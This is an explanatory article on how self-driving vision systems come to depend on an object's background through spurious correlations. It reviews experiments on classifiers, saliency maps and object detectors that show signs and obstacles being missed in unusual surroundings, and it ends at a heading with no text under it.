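# Spurious correlations and missed signs, signals and obstacles in self-driving vision systems

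## What it means for a vision system to depend on the background

Self-driving vehicles use machine vision software to identify and locate objects in camera images and other sensor data. To train a model to recognize stop signs, engineers collect many images in which people have marked the signs, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the marks. The procedure does not specify what a stop sign looks like or which parts of the image the model should use. Since most stop signs stand at junctions, the model can learn to use the junction (the crossing road, the kerb, the painted line) as part of its evidence for the sign. It may then miss a clearly visible sign in a place where signs seldom stand.

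The background, or context, of an object is everything else in the image, including the scene and nearby objects. Background dependence is how much a model's output for an object changes when only the background changes. Laboratory experiments can measure it directly. Showing that it caused a particular crash is much harder, because a vehicle can fail to stop for many reasons, several of which lie in other parts of the system.

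### From sensors to steering

A camera records the light that a scene reflects or emits, so it picks up colour and lettering. Lidar supplies its own light, using laser beams to build a three-dimensional picture, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. Radar does something similar with radio waves and is good at measuring speed. These sensors partly compensate for one another's limits. Waymo (2026), an American operator of driverless taxis, relies on lidar and radar to maintain perception when a camera's view is limited. But a vehicle can detect the colour of a traffic light only with its cameras, unless the light also broadcasts its state by radio.

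Software then works through a series of steps, usually in the order described in *To New Beginnings*, a survey of driving software (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025). Detection finds objects in the sensor data and gives each a box and a label. Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that each object keeps a single identity. Prediction forecasts where each object will go. The planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and a control layer turns that choice into steering and braking.

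Vision systems use two kinds of model to recognise objects. A classifier assigns a label to an image or a cropped part of one. A detector does the harder task of finding the objects in a whole image and gives each a confidence score. A miss, or false negative, is an object that is present but that the system does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported object that is not there, or not there in the sense that matters for driving, such as a stop sign printed on an advertisement.

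Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the public documentation of an open-source driving system, shows where the system can miss an object. The object may be out of range or hidden, so that no sensor records it properly. It may also be recorded but score too low to be kept. Autoware's default lidar detector keeps only objects that score at least 0.35, and one of its camera detectors keeps only those that score at least 0.2. Lower thresholds would recover some real objects but let in more false alarms. The tracker reduces the effect of a brief miss by keeping its track of an object when one detector loses it. A longer miss affects later stages, and Stratil and colleagues note that detection errors propagate through tracking and prediction.

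Some misses come from rules that people wrote. One branch of Autoware groups lidar points into clusters and keeps only the clusters that lie on a mapped lane. For traffic lights, Autoware's default software projects the lights on its map into the camera image and searches there. When it knows the planned route, it considers only the mapped lights on that route, so a temporary light at roadworks gets no search region of its own. From outside, a car that ignores an object because of such a rule looks much like a car whose detector has learned to expect objects in certain places. Engineers can edit a rule or a map directly, but they have to retrain a detector.

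A vehicle can still respond wrongly to an object it has detected correctly. Autoware's standard prediction software forecasts paths from the lanes on its map, and these forecasts can be wrong for a cyclist who ignores the lanes. The planner may also choose the wrong response even when its information about the object is accurate.

An end-to-end driving model learns to turn sensor input directly into a path or driving commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) contrasts this with the older modular design, in which rule-based interfaces connect separately developed parts. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates Tesla's change to 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one neural network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between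 the two. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into an explicit set of objects, a vision-language model interprets rare scenes, a decoder generates the path, and a separate layer checks it, but training signals still run through the whole model.

The design affects how much people can learn after a failure. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether Waymo's fusion component identified it. They can't do this with a pure end-to-end model, because it doesn't output a list of the objects it identified.

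The consequences of a miss depend on whether a human is supervising. With driver assistance, which includes Tesla's supervised product, a human must watch the road at all times and can in principle catch the error. An automated driving system such as Waymo's does all the driving within set limits, and no passenger has to be ready to step in.

### Why training rewards any cue that predicts the label

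Training scores a model by its loss, a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the labels, and adjusts the model to bring down the average loss. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, sort the examples into groups, where each group g is one combination of a label with an incidental feature such as the background. In a slightly simplified notation, the average loss is

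L_avg = Σ P(g) × E[loss in g],

where P(g) is the group's share of the data and E stands for the expected value. The loss in the worst group is

L_wg = max E[loss in g].

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, L_avg, which weights each group by its share of the examples. A model can do very badly on a group that makes up 1 percent of the examples and still have a low average loss. The formula also does not distinguish the object from its surroundings. If junctions predict stop signs in the training data, training favors any use of the junction that lowers the average loss.

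A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label in the training data that does not hold everywhere the system will be used. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal definition, which separates the input features that are relevant to the task, as its designers intend it, from all the others. Any correlation between those other features and the label is spurious, however strong it is. A model that used junctions to predict stop signs would therefore be taking a shortcut even if the two were perfectly correlated in the training data.

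Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, and most stop signs stand at junctions. Others come from the way people gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on all the pictures of one kind of bird and none of the other. A company that collected nearly all its stop-sign images in one suburb would add correlations of this second kind. Neither kind does much harm until there is a distribution shift, which means that conditions in use differ from those in the training data.

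The same survey gives two reasons why a model might rely on the background even when the object is in plain view. Shortcuts are often easier to learn, and models tend to favour them when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. The second reason plausibly applies to road signs, because they fade and branches grow over them, while a junction is large and hard to hide.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy problem to show why the usual tests do not expose a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two classes: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. The network learned position. It did very well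 on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and label. Engineers usually test a network on a random part of the data they have collected, which contains the same regularities as the training data. Telling the rules apart requires test images that differ systematically from the training images.

### Cows, camera traps and swapped backgrounds

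The best-known example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For a third picture, also by the sea, the most specific animal label was "mammal". These pictures illustrate the failure, but three are too few to show how common it is.

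The same paper's measurements come from camera-trap pictures of wild animals in the American Southwest. Camera traps take pictures when something warm or moving passes, and they stay in one spot, so each photographs many animals against nearly the same background. Beery and colleagues trained models on pictures from ten locations, then tested them on other pictures from those locations and on pictures from nine new ones. A classifier working on whole images got 19 percent wrong at the familiar locations and 41 percent at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the errors to 8 and 20 percent, a slightly larger relative gap. Training on more pictures from the familiar locations helped little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6 percent with a quarter of the available images, 83.0 percent with half and 83.4 percent with all of them.

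The drop was smaller for detectors, whose mean average precision (a standard score on which 100 is perfect) fell from about 77 at familiar locations to about 71 at new ones. The gap nearly closed when the researchers took the most confident detection from each burst of frames. This matters for driving because a car's camera records the same object many times as the car approaches it.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the background, because a new location also brings different lighting, a different viewpoint and sometimes a different type of camera. The experiment therefore measures the effect of unfamiliar places as a whole. It is still a useful test of that effect, and *WildIng* (2026) uses the data to study recognition across regions.

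Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public image collection, and covered nine broad classes such as dog, vehicle and insect. In one test set, the new background came from a picture of the same class. In another, it came from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Both sets contain traces of the editing, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects what the background contains. The difference ranged from 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and its training data. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 82.3 percent with matching backgrounds and 76.3 percent with random ones after training on the full ImageNet collection. After training on only the nine classes, it scored 89.9 and 75.6 percent.

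Models that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone, with the object removed, still labelled 40 to 50 percent of images correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. For about 35 percent of images, a normally trained model labelled the original photograph correctly but got it wrong when the object was placed on a random background. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and for 87.5 percent of objects they found at least one that made the model name the background's class instead. Because that search looked for the worst case, the 87.5 percent figure is not a failure rate to expect on a road.

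More accurate models tended to depend less on the background, but adding more training images of the same kind did not noticeably shrink the gap. The difference between the two sets of ResNet-50 figures remained unexplained.

Geirhos and colleagues grouped such results under the name "shortcut learning". In one of their examples, a network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. In another, a network detected pneumonia partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray. They warn that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, so scale alone is unlikely to remove the problem. Researchers have since run similar tests on traffic signs and on the objects that detectors must find in street scenes.

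### A worked example

A detector can score well overall and still miss every sign in one kind of place, provided few of the test signs are there. Suppose a detector adds a score for the sign, 3 if it is clear and 2 if it is faded, to a score for the background, +2 at an ordinary junction and −1 anywhere else. It reports a sign when the sum is 2.5 or more. At ordinary junctions the sums are 5 and 4, so it detects both clear and faded signs. Elsewhere the sums are 2 and 1, so it misses both. Trained networks do not separate the two kinds of evidence so neatly, but engineers have combined them before. *Using the Forest* describes how to combine a representation of the whole scene with an object detector.

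| Sign | Place | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ordinary junction | 3 + 2 = 5 | Reported |
| Faded | Ordinary junction | 2 + 2 = 4 | Reported |
| Clear | Elsewhere | 3 − 1 = 2 | Missed |
| Faded | Elsewhere | 2 − 1 = 1 | Missed |

Recall is the share of the signs present that a detector reports. If a detector reports every sign at ordinary junctions and none elsewhere, its recall is 99 percent in a town where 99 percent of signs stand at ordinary junctions, and 70 percent in a town where 70 percent do. The signs in the second town are no harder to see. In the first town, the missed signs are too few to lower the average much. In the terms that Ye and colleagues use, the detector's average error there is 1 percent and its worst-group error is 100 percent.

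Better training in the first town would not remove the penalty for unusual places. Suppose that 1 percent of the real signs there stand away from junctions, compared with half of the lookalikes. Statisticians often measure evidence as the natural logarithm of a ratio, in this case the share of signs found in a given kind of place divided by the share of lookalikes found there. If the background and the sign's appearance are independent sources of evidence, the correct figure for a place away from junctions is ln(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. An ideal detector for that town would therefore rely on the background even more than the detector in the example does, and its rule would become a bad one only when the detector was used elsewhere.

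Deleting the background evidence also makes the detector miss faded signs at ordinary junctions, which it used to find. With the threshold still at 2.5, every clear sign scores 3 and passes wherever it stands, but every faded sign scores 2 and fails. If more than 1 percent of the signs in the first town are faded, overall recall there goes down. Lowering the threshold to 2 would recover the faded signs, but it would also cause false alarms from anything that looks as much like a sign as a faded one does.

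### The case for using context

Many engineers would not call background dependence a fault, because surroundings carry real information, especially when the object's own image is poor. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, gives the example of a blurred shape on a desk, which could be almost anything in isolation but is probably a keyboard if it sits in front of a monitor and next to a mouse. The same reasoning applies to a sign that looks small in the distance or is half-hidden behind a van. A detector can also use context to decide where to search first, which saves time.

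Experiments with people support this. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2008), in *From Appearance to Context-Based Recognition*, found that viewers needed the surrounding scene to recognise objects accurately in low-resolution images. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) later found that viewers given only the context did about as well as viewers given only the object's appearance. Oliva and Torralba (2007) add that the benefit should depend on how strongly the object is associated with the scene. Context should therefore help more with a fire hydrant, which belongs on the pavement, than with a plate, which might be on a table, a shelf or a wall.

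Human drivers also rely on context, and they can miss objects that appear in unexpected places. *Self-explaining roads* (Theeuwes, 2021) describes an experiment in which experienced drivers searched pictures of road scenes for a traffic sign, a cyclist or a pedestrian. They were faster and more accurate when the object was where they expected it. When it was somewhere unexpected, such as a sign on the left side of the road, they often answered that it was not there. *What controls attention in natural environments?* (2001) similarly reports that drivers' detection of stop signs in a virtual driving environment varied heavily with the local surroundings and with the instructions they had received.

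So a human standard would not require zero background dependence. Geirhos and colleagues do maintain that missing context affects people much less than networks, and Xiao and colleagues think their models rely on backgrounds more than people do, at least on photographs with a recognisable object. The useful distinction seems to be whether the background helps identify an object when its image is weak or outweighs the image when it is strong. In the worked example, the background is a benefit when it helps the detector find a faded sign at a junction, and the failure is when it makes the detector miss a clear sign at a car park exit. A detector that used background evidence only for faded signs would miss only the faded ones in unusual places.

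### Four questions for an incident

When a vehicle fails to respond to a sign, light or obstacle, four questions help distinguish background dependence from the other explanations.

Engineers should be able to tell from the vehicle's log whether the system sensed and recognised the object, if the log holds both the sensor recordings and the boxes, labels and scores for the seconds before the failure. If the detection was steady and correct, the fault lies in a later stage, such as prediction, planning, a hand-written rule or the human supervisor. A pure end-to-end model may have no boxes to inspect, in which case engineers have to use the vehicle's behaviour or extra tests on the model to infer whether it recognised the object.

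Somebody has to examine the recorded frames to check whether they showed the object clearly enough to recognise. Beery and colleagues list six things that made their animals hard to recognise: poor light, motion blur, small size, occlusion, camouflage, and a partial view at close range. Most have counterparts on the road. If glare has wiped out a sign, the background is a poor explanation for the miss. In the worked example, sign evidence of 0 gives a sum of 2 even at an ordinary junction, so the detector misses the sign there too. Cases where the image is only partly degraded are harder to judge, because Beery's results suggest that models cope better with such difficulties in familiar places.

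Whether an object's surroundings were unusual depends on the training data, where a scene that strikes a person as odd may be common. The best evidence would be a count of how often the training set shows that kind of object in that kind of place, but normally only the developer can provide this. As a substitute, an outside investigator can consult road-design standards or survey how often such objects occur in such places.

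A counterfactual replay tests whether ordinary surroundings would have changed the result by running the recorded sensor data again with only the background changed. The object keeps its pixels, size and lighting, but an ordinary junction replaces the scene behind it. A second version, with a different unusual scene pasted in, controls for traces of editing, much as Xiao and colleagues did with their matching backgrounds. In the worked example, a clear sign goes from 2 to 5 when its surroundings become ordinary, so the background decided the outcome. At least one company, Waymo, has much of the technology for such replays, in a simulator that can take a real scene and alter the weather, time of day, traffic lights and other road users. The simulator's sensor data are synthetic, however, and a replay is only as trustworthy as the rendering. Without a replay, a miss with a clear image in an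 unusual place could be due to background dependence, but it could equally be due to a sign's unfamiliar design.

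## Traffic sign classifiers trained with and without matching backgrounds

Nobody can collect two large sets of real road-sign photographs that differ only in their backgrounds, but rendering software can produce something close to that. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered more than half a million images of German signs to measure how much a classifier gains or loses by using a sign's background. Networks trained on signs with likely backgrounds usually did worse when the backgrounds no longer matched, but the drop was mostly less than a tenth of a percentage point.

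### The German benchmark and its synthetic counterpart

The study builds on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has about 52,000 real images in 43 classes. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum used it for a competition in 2011. According to INI Benchmark, the organisers' website, the winning committee of neural networks identified 99.46 percent of the signs correctly, compared with 98.84 percent for people and 96.14 percent for a random forest, an older machine-learning method. INI Benchmark's *gtsrb results* lists a top score of 99.71 percent on the later leaderboard.

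Each image contains one sign with a border of 10 percent around it, according to INI Benchmark's *gtsrb dataset*, so entrants did not have to find the signs. If the border is a tenth of the sign's width on every side, the box around the sign fills about 69 percent of the image (1/1.2²).

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) presents a synthetic counterpart with 105,500 images in 211 classes. The software puts a three-dimensional sign on a pole, centres the camera on it and surrounds the scene with a photographic panorama that supplies the background and the light. A generative network trained on more than 200 worn signs adds dirt and fading, and further steps add blur, noise and exposure errors.

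To check the realism of the synthetic images, they trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image classifier, on synthetic images of the 43 GTSRB classes and tested it on the real photographs. It scored 98.3 percent, against 99.9 percent after training on real photographs. The gap of 1.6 points is small, but it is many times larger than any effect of the background on accuracy in the later study, so the size of those effects might be different on real images.

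### Six datasets

The background study covers 82 sign classes, including all 43 from GTSRB. Sielemann and colleagues used the German traffic code to decide whether each sign is most likely to stand in an urban setting, a natural one or either. For example, they assigned wildlife warnings to natural settings and warnings about children to urban ones. In the matched datasets ("correlated" in the paper), every sign appears in its likely setting. In the shuffled datasets ("uncorrelated"), the software picks each sign's background at random from 70 urban and 70 natural panoramas.

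There are six datasets, as both kinds come with no, medium or high camera variation. At the high level, the sideways viewing angle has a standard deviation of 26.6 degrees. Each dataset has 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. The researchers spread shapes and colours as evenly as they could between the urban and natural signs, so that a network could not use a feature such as colour as a proxy for the setting. They also included signs that are easy to confuse, such as left and right curves.

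The urban and natural panoramas also differ in lighting. Thirteen urban panoramas show night scenes, compared with four natural ones, and thirteen urban panoramas have artificial light, compared with one natural one. Because the panorama also lights the sign, a network could learn something about the setting from the sign's surface. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the setting and its light.

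Sielemann and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset: ConvNeXt-Small, the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, and ResNet-50, an older design. They repeated the training three times from different random starting points. From each run they kept the final version and the version that scored best on the corresponding test set.

### A consistent but very small loss

The table gives the average accuracy of the best-scoring versions of ConvNeXt-Small, in percent.

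| Camera variation | Trained on matched, tested on matched | Trained on matched, tested on shuffled | Trained on shuffled, tested on matched | Trained on shuffled, tested on shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.88 | 99.80 | 99.87 | 99.83 |
| Medium | 99.85 | 99.81 | 99.81 | 99.82 |
| High | 99.37 | 99.32 | 99.33 | 99.39 |

With no camera variation, the accuracy of the network trained on matched backgrounds fell from 99.88 percent on matched test images to 99.80 percent on shuffled ones, or about 39 extra errors in 49,200 images. Some of that drop probably has nothing to do with what the network had learned about backgrounds, because the network trained on shuffled backgrounds also did 0.04 points worse on the shuffled test than on the matched one. The two networks were 0.03 points apart on the shuffled test, or about 15 images.

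There are 18 comparisons like this, covering three networks, three camera levels and two saved versions. In 16 of them, the lowest of the four scores came from training on matched backgrounds and testing on shuffled ones. Both exceptions came from ResNet-50 at high camera variation. The largest drop between the two tests was 0.11 points, for ConvNeXt-Tiny with no camera variation.

Classifiers trained on matched backgrounds scored up to 0.04 points higher on the matched tests and 0.01 to 0.08 points lower on the shuffled tests. Across the 18 comparisons, the average gain was about 0.02 points and the average loss was about 0.04.

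Differences this small can still be statistically clear when the test sets are large and repeated training runs give nearly the same score. The standard deviation between runs was usually below 0.03 points. Sielemann and colleagues also ran a permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The p-value for the gain on matched tests was 0.0001. This is probably too low, because the test treated the 54 pairs of results as independent, although the two saved versions of each network come from the same training run. The direction of the effect is still very consistent.

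### Why the background mattered so little

The background can change a network's answer only when the sign itself leaves some doubt, which is rare in these images. The sign is at the centre of the picture, and most of the street is out of view. Every network classified more than 99 percent of the images correctly under every condition. When the sign alone is enough for a correct answer, using the background can reduce the training loss only slightly.

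The setting also gives little information about which sign is present. A classifier needs log₂ 82, or about 6.4, bits of information to tell 82 equally common classes apart. Knowing whether the setting is urban or natural provides at most one bit, and less when some signs are common in both. It probably does not help distinguish left-curve signs from right-curve signs, which stand on the same kinds of road.

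About half the time, random shuffling still leaves an urban sign in an urban setting or a rural sign in a natural one, so the average loss understates the effect on signs that are out of place. But even if those signs account for the whole loss, the average effect on them would be only a few tenths of a point.

Xiao and colleagues found much larger differences when they swapped the backgrounds of everyday photographs. The objects in those photographs varied far more in appearance than standardised signs do, and the backgrounds were much more predictive of the class.

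Classifiers still misidentify some cropped signs. For *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million images in 454 classes from around the world. ConvNeXt-Small scored 94.3 percent on them, and CLIP, which had first learned from images paired with text, scored 95.3 percent. On crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, they scored 90.9 and 93.1 percent. The background might matter more for signs this small, but Zhao and colleagues did not vary it separately.

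The Fraunhofer networks also had an easier task than a vehicle does. They chose one of 82 sign names for every image, so they could mistake one sign for another but could not miss a sign altogether. The experiment did not include a detector, which would be needed to find signs in a whole street scene. It also did not include rain, snow, fog or heavy occlusion, which Sielemann and colleagues propose for future tests. Context would be most useful to a classifier in those conditions.

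### How much importance the networks gave the sign

Besides accuracy, the researchers measured which parts of each image influenced the network's answer. They used saliency methods, which score each region of an image and show the scores as a heat map. Kernel SHAP uses only the network's inputs and outputs. In this study it divided each image into 49 square blocks, blanked out different combinations of them 1,000 times, and estimated each block's contribution from the changes in the output. GradCAM instead uses the patterns that a late layer of the network has detected, weighting each one by how strongly the score for the chosen class depends on it.

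Sielemann and colleagues then calculated what they call the pixel ratio:

pixel ratio = positive importance on the sign / positive importance in the whole image.

A ratio of 1 would mean that all the positive importance was on the sign. The table shows the ratios, as percentages, for networks trained without camera variation. The test images all had matched backgrounds and a frontal view.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, trained on matched | Kernel SHAP, trained on shuffled | GradCAM, trained on matched | GradCAM, trained on shuffled |
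|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 63.3 | 65.9 | 58.7 | 54.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 61.9 | 63.7 | 68.7 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.1 | 74.2 | 90.4 | 91.9 |

Training on matched backgrounds moved importance away from the sign in 15 of 18 comparisons across all camera levels and both methods. The shift was at most 2.6 percentage points with Kernel SHAP and 12.8 with GradCAM. Its direction agrees with the accuracy results, but the smallest shifts should be read cautiously because the ratios appear to come from one training run per network. The published confidence intervals are narrow, but they cover variation between images rather than between training runs.

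The two methods also give conflicting results. For ConvNeXt-Small with no camera variation, Kernel SHAP indicates that matched training increased the importance of the background, while GradCAM indicates that it reduced it. GradCAM assigns much less importance to the sign for ConvNeXt-Small than for ConvNeXt-Tiny, while Kernel SHAP assigns slightly more.

Kernel SHAP placed 34 percent of the importance outside the sign even when ConvNeXt-Small was trained on shuffled backgrounds, which carry no information about the class. Training on matching backgrounds raised this only to 37 percent, so most of the importance outside the sign must come from something other than a link between background and class. Sielemann and colleagues suggest the sign's outline, since a network has to compare the sign with what lies behind it to see whether it is round or triangular.

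They tested this idea by training networks on signs of a single shape, where the outline no longer helps to tell the classes apart. The sign's share rose by 2.7 to 8.0 points, which under Kernel SHAP is more than the effect of matching the backgrounds. However, these networks had only 25 classes to learn instead of 82, which may account for part of the rise. The coarse blocks may also explain some of the importance assigned to the background, because a block that straddles the edge of a sign spreads its importance over both sides.

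A larger shift in importance did not come with a larger loss of accuracy either. For the final versions of ConvNeXt-Small, the Kernel SHAP gap between matched and shuffled training shrank from 2.6 points with no camera variation to 0.5 points with high variation. Over the same range, the accuracy deficit from matched training on the shuffled test grew from 0.03 to 0.08 points. The comparison is imperfect because all the heat maps came from frontal images, but it does not support using the pixel ratio to predict how badly a network will do in unusual surroundings.

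### What a heat map can prove

Engineers often treat importance on the background as evidence of a bad classifier. Sielemann and colleagues made the same assumption in their earlier work. When they added motion blur to synthetic signs, the share of importance on the sign fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and they took this as a decline in the quality of the explanation. The drop could equally be a sensible response to a sign that is harder to read.

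In the 2025 study, Sielemann and colleagues argue that attention to the background is not in itself a fault. Networks trained with matched backgrounds did better on new images with the same regularities, and the real world also has such regularities. A network may also need the background to make out the sign's shape. They write that whether this attention is desirable depends on the design context. Their results support that view, though the benefit disappeared once the settings were random. Someone who expects a system to encounter many signs in unusual places would have reason to prefer the shuffled training, even though the difference in this study was tiny.

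A more basic problem with judging a heat map by the object's outline is that the model may use features outside it. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine a label from those a model uses. A heat map should show the features the model uses, including any spurious ones. If a model relies on the road behind a sign, an accurate map will highlight the road. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes the same point about photographs of birds, where the bird's outline is not the correct map if the model also uses the background.

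The maps can also be wrong. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use the lower part of an image, yet methods from the GradCAM family still assigned importance to that part. A map can also miss a shortcut because the cue is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to identify sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures. GradCAM could not reveal this when applied to a misclassified test picture without the patch.

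Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested several explanation methods on models deliberately trained to use a spurious cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. Heat maps could reveal a visible tag to someone who already suspected it, but they worked less well for blur. They also sometimes wrongly indicated that a model was using a cue. In a study with 200 participants, none of the methods helped people who had not been told what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some methods may detect unknown cues.

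To establish which models used a cue, Adebayo and colleagues added it to images that lacked it, rather than relying on heat maps, and counted how often each model switched to the class associated with the cue. They classed a model as dependent on the cue if it switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time. A counterfactual replay of a road incident applies the same logic, and a heat map could at most suggest which part of the background to change.

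## Object detectors tested on the same objects in changed surroundings

The classifiers of cropped German signs lost very little accuracy when the backgrounds were unexpected. A detector also has to find the object, so the surroundings can affect whether it detects the object. Several research groups have tested this by keeping the objects in a photograph and changing what is around them. Detectors often missed more objects after the change, but how many more depended on the kind of object and on what the researchers changed. Only one of these experiments had separate results for stop signs, and in that one, hiding nearby objects made almost no difference.

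### The elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions into a picture of a living room. Both pictures came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined 80 kinds of object. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, was one of the strongest designs of the time and had been trained to recognise elephants on the same collection. At many positions it missed the elephant, and at one it labelled it a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books, and relabelled a chair as a couch.

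Rosenfeld and colleagues then moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. They compared the boxes around the original objects before and after, and counted a position as disturbed if the average overlap fell below one half, which happened at 20.6 percent of positions. Often the pasted object was covering something, and the figure was 4.5 percent at positions where it covered nothing. Both percentages describe the effect on the original objects, not how often the detector missed the pasted one.

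Unusual combinations of objects are only one possible cause of the errors. Pasting also creates abrupt edges that real photographs lack, and detectors mix information from neighbouring parts of the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this mixing feature interference and consider it the likely root of most of the errors. In one example, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label, but also blanking the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat changed it to cat. When the researchers then put random noise outside the box, the label became dog.

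Detectors also made errors when an object was copied to another place in its own photograph, which added no new kind of object to the scene. The elephant picture therefore shows that detectors are sensitive to surroundings, but it does not show how much of that sensitivity comes from learned expectations about where elephants belong.

### Scoring how well an object fits a scene

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, set out to measure the effect of those expectations. They tested five detectors: Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR, and the more recent RF-DETR, D-FINE and YOLO26M. To sort backgrounds from unlikely to typical, they scored each pairing of an object o with a type of scene p by its normalised pointwise mutual information:

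NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / (−log₂ P(o, p)).

Here P(o) is the share of images that contain the object, P(p) is the share that show the scene, and P(o, p) is the share that contain the object and show the scene. The score is 0 if the object and scene appear together as often as chance would predict. It approaches 1 if they always appear together and −1 if they never do. Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated the shares by running a separate detector on about 1.8 million pictures of 365 types of scene. Pizza scored 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

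As an invented example, suppose that 2 percent of images contain a stop sign and 1 percent show a junction. By chance, both would appear in 0.02 percent of images. If both actually appear in 0.5 percent, which is 25 times as many, the score is 4.64/7.64, or about 0.61. A pairing can be quite unusual and still have a mildly negative score. Suppose that another 1 percent of images show a car park, and that 0.005 percent show a stop sign in one. That is a quarter of the chance rate, but the score is −2/14.29, or about −0.14.

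The score measures how often things occur together, not whether an edited picture looks realistic. It seems to reflect regularities that detectors share. When the researchers recalculated it from the output of each of the five detectors, the results correlated with the original scores at between 0.68 and 0.78.

### Misses on new backgrounds

The main experiment used 1,079 photographs that each contained one marked object. Software cut out each object and blended it into 30 natural backgrounds, spread along the scale from unlikely to typical. The backgrounds contained no detectable objects. The table compares the results with those on the original photographs.

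| Detector | Change in misses | Change in false alarms | Average precision kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | 89% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | 78% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | 93% |

The percentage increases in misses look large partly because most of these detectors probably missed few objects to begin with. If a detector misses 5 objects in 100, a 159 percent increase raises that to about 13. It then finds 87 objects instead of 95, or 92 percent as many, which is close to the share of average precision that YOLO26M kept. An engineer who looked only at average precision could fail to notice that misses had more than doubled.

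The drop in false alarms is probably due in part to the choice of backgrounds. The researchers picked backgrounds without detectable objects, whereas ordinary photographs contain many things that a detector can mistake for something else.

The size of the increase in misses also depends on which backgrounds are averaged. The figures in the table give equal weight to every part of the compatibility scale, including its extremes. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with backgrounds sorted by how often the object and scene occur together, without correcting for how common each is. The average change in misses then ranged from −15 to +23 percent, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than in the original photographs. With a deliberately meaningless score, which compared only the spelling of the descriptions, misses rose by 40 to 126 percent. The total number of reported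 objects fell by 32 to 43 percent in both of these versions. The finding that detectors report fewer objects on new backgrounds is therefore robust, but the 90 to 227 percent increase in misses cannot be used to predict what happens when a car enters an unfamiliar street.

The main experiment covered 30 kinds of object, including traffic lights, cars, buses, cats and sofas, but not stop signs. A second run covered all 80 COCO categories, which include stop signs. It measured the result for one object in each photograph while keeping the others, and misses rose by 24 to 72 percent. Zlotnikov and colleagues do not break down either result by category, so their experiments do not show how much a new background affects the detection of a stop sign or a traffic light.

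### The same pattern in unaltered photographs

The researchers also looked for the effect in unedited photographs. They used a scene classifier to label 4,952 COCO pictures, then ranked the 36,335 objects in them by how well each fitted its scene. The detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the worst-fitting fifth than in the middle fifth, and their average precision was 23 to 35 percent lower.

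Pasting cannot explain this result, but the two groups contained different objects. A car in a photograph of a kitchen may be small and visible only through a window. One group may also contain more objects from categories that are hard to detect. The edited pictures avoid these differences by using the same object on every background. Because the two experiments have different weaknesses, their agreement about unlikely scenes is stronger evidence than either result alone.

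### Missing boxes rather than low scores

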